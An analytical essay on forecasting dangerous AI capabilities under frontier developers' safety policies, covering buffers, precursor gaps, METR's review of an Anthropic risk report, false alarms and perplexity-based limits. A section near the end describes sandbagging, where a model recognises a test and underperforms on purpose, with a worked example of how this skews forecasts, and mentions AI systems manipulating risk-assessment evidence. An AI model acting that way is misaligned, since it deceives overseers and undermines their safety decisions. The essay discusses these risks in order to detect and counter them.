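If a model triggered a test, Anthropic would continue training it only with the next level's security measures in place. If those measures were not ready, it would pause and investigate. It could update the policy and then replace a test that proved too cautious, but a model close to the next level would have to wait for the measures. If a model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, including the chance that it would reach the next level. These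 forecasts were for executives and the board and did not bind the company.

### From a fixed buffer to risk reports

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

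The same revision extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answered. The company found that the three-month interval left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. A longer interval can allow better measurements, but the forecast must then cover twice as much time.

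Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made forecasting one of four parts of a full assessment, along with analysing threats, running tests and eliciting the model's best performance. Staff had to estimate informally how much elicitation would improve and how the model would score on the same tasks at the next full assessment. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. The company therefore bore the burden of proof, but the policy gave no number for "far enough".

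The 2025 policy also used an easier ability as a precursor, the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. As long as models could not do this, Anthropic considered its thresholds for automated AI research out of reach. METR's estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that models could already do this by February 2026. That month Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of the two research thresholds, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

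Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy around risk reports, which assess its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk together. The July 2026 version requires a report every three to six months, whether or not Anthropic releases a model. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed.

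The current threshold for automated AI research is met under either of two conditions. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that the rate of progress itself, and not just researchers' productivity, doubles relative to both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. For the second condition, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

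Anthropic has to observe or expect this doubling, so a forecast alone could meet the second condition. This matters because observing a change of pace takes months, as the disagreement over METR's finding of acceleration at Anthropic shows. But a forecast is now less likely to stop development, because Anthropic has weakened its commitment to pause. In 2023, it promised to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. In 2026, it promises to delay a model at this threshold only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, though it may choose to pause in other circumstances too. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

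### Alert thresholds and safety margins at other companies

Google DeepMind began with a similar approach. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were meant to warn if a model might reach a "critical capability level" before the next round. The company promised an adequate buffer but didn't specify its size. To cover the whole interval between tests, the buffer would have to exceed a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company also intended to forecast when models would reach the critical levels.

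Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the warning level an alert threshold. The main assessment now takes place before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. The company may test more often or change the alert threshold if models improve too quickly for the existing buffer.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company finds that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. Moving the threshold is reasonable after a false alarm, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by making the next one harder to trigger. According to the framework, these assessments often involve some subjective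 analysis. Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has also tracked lower capability levels in some areas, where models may already pose significant risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets measurable thresholds at two main levels, High and Critical, for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits not to deploy models that cross these thresholds until it has built sufficient safeguards. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the April 2025 version, the company had not yet specified what it would do about Critical capabilities.

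OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements. It adds safety margins and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule it out. This caution protects against some gaps in the evidence about the current model, but it does not necessarily give any warning about the next one.

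| Policy | When the company tests or reports | Margin below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2025 | After a fourfold increase or six months of post-training gains | "Sufficiently" far below, with no number |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | No fixed buffer |
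| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Goal of every sixfold increase and every three months | "Adequate" buffer, with no number |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Before a new frontier model's first external release and after important improvements | Adjustable alert threshold |
| OpenAI | Before deployment, and possibly at other stages | "Appropriate" margins, with no number |

### The forecasting duty in the European Union

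The European Union's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models. A code of practice from July 2025, which the European Commission describes as voluntary, offers them one way to show that they comply. These obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not begin enforcing them until a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

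The code requires companies with the most capable models to forecast future capabilities as well as test their models. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the forecasting task as estimating when AI systems might reach higher levels of capability that could pose systemic risks. At the meeting, a taskforce of companies that had signed the code discussed how to make these estimates, including by combining several companies' estimates into a view of the whole industry.

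Combining companies' estimates would give regulators information that outsiders lack, such as the effect of unreleased models and planned training runs. But if the companies all made the same assumptions, their errors would be correlated, and combining the estimates would reduce error less. Regulators would therefore learn more from seeing each company's estimate and reasons than from the average alone.

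The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also recognises that a risk assessment should cover the model and, as far as developers can reasonably foresee them, the software around it and the computing resources available at inference.

### Why testing alone can be too late

Safeguards take time and staff to put in place. When Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, it did not expect to implement it until early 2025. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the security required for its next level would take 5–10% of its employees. A company that starts this work only when a model crosses a threshold will either be unprotected or have to stop and wait.

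To avoid this, it can work backwards from the time it needs:

warning level = threshold / 2^(preparation time / doubling time)

Suppose a company considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous and needs nine months to prepare safeguards. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it has to start preparing when its best model has a horizon of about 7 hours. If it waits until 40 hours, the horizon will be about 226 hours by the time the safeguards are ready. If the doubling time falls to two months, the company has to start when the horizon is less than 2 hours.

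Many risks also begin before release. In 2023, Anthropic distinguished the risks of deploying a model from those of merely possessing it, since someone could steal the weights or the model could escape during internal use. A test just before release comes too late to prevent either. Internal use matters more as companies have models do a larger share of the companies' research.

OpenAI learned late that a model called Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, which include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, reports that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances. The night before publication, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. The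 company began introducing stricter security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

The decision was quick, but staff were already using the model. By contrast, OpenAI had described its preparations for High capabilities in biology in June 2025, while its models were still approaching that threshold. The two cases show the practical difference between preparing for a threshold and discovering that a model may have crossed it, though they do not prove that a forecast would have given enough warning about Astra.

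### When a precursor gives too little warning

A buffer works only if the warning sign, a precursor ability, appears well before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists seven assumptions behind forecasts of dangerous capabilities. Among other things, developers must anticipate every important way a future model could cause harm, choose precursors that the dangerous ability requires, and keep track of everything that makes models more capable. The gap in compute between the precursor and the dangerous ability must also be large enough for a test to detect the precursor before the dangerous ability appears.

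Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly justify this last assumption, because no method can predict the size of the gap between the precursor ability and the dangerous one, or even whether a gap exists. A single underlying improvement could produce both abilities at once. A model might also find a dangerous method that does not require the precursor. Their companion paper distinguishes between a gap shorter than the interval between tests and a precursor that gives no warning. More frequent tests would help only with the first problem.

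Some measured gaps are indeed short. When Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weaker models to predict four abilities, their earliest successful forecasts came at 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. If tests are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and the warning could begin at any point between them, then for a gap no larger than the test interval

chance that a test falls within the gap = ln(gap) / ln(test interval)

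If developers test at every fourfold increase, a 1.9-fold gap gives only a 46% chance of a test in time. A 4.3-fold gap guarantees a test in time, but could leave very little time to act on the result. With tests at every sixfold increase, the chances fall to 36% for the smaller gap and 81% for the larger one. These gaps are for ordinary abilities such as answering exam questions, and the gaps for dangerous abilities could be longer or shorter.

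A dangerous ability may appear without any warning from the precursors a developer tracks, which is a good reason not to treat the absence of a warning as proof of safety. It is a much weaker reason not to forecast at all, because a company that tests only for the dangerous ability gets no advance warning even when a useful precursor exists. Developers can also use several unrelated precursors, test more often as success rates rise, and check their forecasts on past abilities.

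Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify their assumptions. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would have to stop if they were inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the requirement to stop, since outsiders could see which ones a safety argument depends on. That requirement would probably stop most frontier development today, because Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that many of the assumptions cannot yet be well justified. This could be a flaw in the proposal or its intended effect, depending on how dangerous the next models are likely to be.

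They also wrote in 2024 that forecasters had no track record to support their predictions. Forecasters now have a track record on benchmark scores, where their forecasts have usually been too low, but still have very little of one on dangerous abilities. This is a reason to use larger buffers than a central forecast would suggest.

### Judgement and METR's review of Anthropic

A company that wants to release a model has an interest in forecasting that the model will be safe. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how judgement can enter a forecast. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying mainly on its survey of 16 employees.

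The most important question asked employees to forecast whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 49% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low.

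Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so mistakes in the other direction could have gone uncorrected. The survey's title and wording also made clear that it was meant to help rule out the higher risk level, which may have influenced the answers.

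Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never answered the question directly. METR criticised the company for counting the missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that ruling out full automation is not enough, because AI could speed up research dramatically by writing code, running experiments and analysing results while people still chose the direction.

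METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The public use came after the release decision, so it could not have informed it. Anthropic was probably right about this model, but its method would be a poor basis for releasing a more capable one.

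Testing also depends on judgement, because a company chooses which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and what score counts as a pass. An advantage of numerical forecasts is that others can score them later. If a company repeatedly gives its next model a 2% chance of crossing a threshold, and the models keep crossing it, others can see that the forecasts were too low. A forecast that only says "unlikely" is much harder to score, and so is one that the company keeps private.

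Such surveys would be more informative if, as METR suggested, they had more respondents, used neutral wording, and either offered an option for chances below 1% or let employees give any percentage. METR also recommended reporting leading indicators, such as the efficiency of training algorithms and spending on research inputs. Companies could go further by registering forecasts with an outside body before training, together with the results that would make them add safeguards. OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's coding scores before training ended, so registering forecasts is practical for at least some abilities.

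Outside review helps only if reviewers are free to report what they find. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. METR wants future reviews to allow redactions but no general veto.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This would distort a forecast as well as the test result. Suppose the odds of success on a dangerous task rise tenfold with each model generation, giving true success rates of 0.5%, 4.8% and 33%. If the third model deliberately fails half the times it could succeed, evaluators see 17%. They calculate from the last two results that the odds rise only fourfold per generation, and forecast a 44% success rate for the fourth model instead of 83%.

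OpenAI's examples of the lowest level of loss-of-control risk include a model that can recognise an evaluation when prompted and underperform when told to. Doing so without instructions would be more serious. Anthropic raises a related possibility for when AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Evaluators would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence, including the figures used in forecasts.

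If a model deliberately underperforms on a test, a trend can help evaluators notice, because a result far below the forecast is a reason to investigate. Forecasts from small training runs may also be less vulnerable to deliberate underperformance, if the small models are not capable enough to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. But comparing a result with the forecast cannot detect a modest shortfall, since forecasts often miss by as much even when no model is underperforming on purpose. The comparison also fails if every recent model underperforms, because the trend itself is then too low.

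Fine-tuning on correct solutions can make it harder for a model to hide an ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work when people can supply examples, but not when a model has found a type of attack that nobody else knows. It can also help to make tests look like ordinary use and to monitor what models do inside the company. None of these methods guarantees that a model will show its full ability, so a forecast that a model will remain safe is weakest for models that can recognise tests and have a reason to fail them. Evidence of danger is more trustworthy, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks when evaluators check the results properly.

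### The cost of false alarms

An early warning system will sometimes warn about safe models. Suppose 10 of 100 models are about to become dangerous, and an alarm goes off for nine of them. If it also goes off for 20% of the other 90, it produces 18 false alarms, so two thirds of all alarms are false. If each alarm stopped development for months, the company would soon want to ignore the alarms or raise the trigger level.

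Whether a warning justifies action depends on the cost of that action. Let F be the cost of preparing when it turns out to be unnecessary, and D the extra harm from being unprepared when a model really is dangerous. If p is the probability of danger, preparing is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + D)

With D at 200 and F at 10, a company should act at any probability above about 5%. For a long pause, with F at 100, the probability has to exceed 33%. A company can therefore respond to a weak warning with small steps, such as running more tests or ordering security equipment, and save a pause for stronger evidence.

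A pause can also make AI less safe if less careful competitors continue, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause. This argument has some force, but any company can use it to justify continuing, and F is hard to estimate for a company that would lose revenue by stopping. The argument also applies mainly to pauses by a single company. Shared limits would reduce the problem, but the companies would first have to agree on what to measure.

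### Limiting capability growth by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

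Perplexity has an advantage for a rule that must apply before training, because it follows directly from loss, the quantity developers can forecast most accurately from small runs. A company could therefore estimate before a large run whether the model would cross the limit. If so, it could start on safeguards or choose a smaller run.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), offering to collaborate but arguing against perplexity as the measure. One of his objections is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. By his figures, if a loss below 0.89 had required new safeguards, GPT-4.5 would have needed them but the much more capable o3 would not.

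Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure. For example, a company could leave text similar to the test text out of pre-training and teach the missing skills afterwards. The model would then predict the test text badly but be no less capable. Companies would also need to agree on the text and on whether to measure a model before or after post-training.

Kaplan's third objection is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could use it to keep making its models more capable without changing their pre-training loss. Progress would then shift to the stage of training where forecasts based on loss are least useful.

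These objections are strong against using perplexity as the only limit but weaker against using it as one of several triggers, because a large fall in loss is still a good reason to expect new abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy used loss on a set of test text as an example of how to track effective compute, but the company also tested every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. By 2025 it still had no precise measure of those improvements, so it counted them in months of calendar time. A shared limit would need a better measure of them. It would also need a reason for choosing one value over another, but Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at the next values OpenAI expects to reach.
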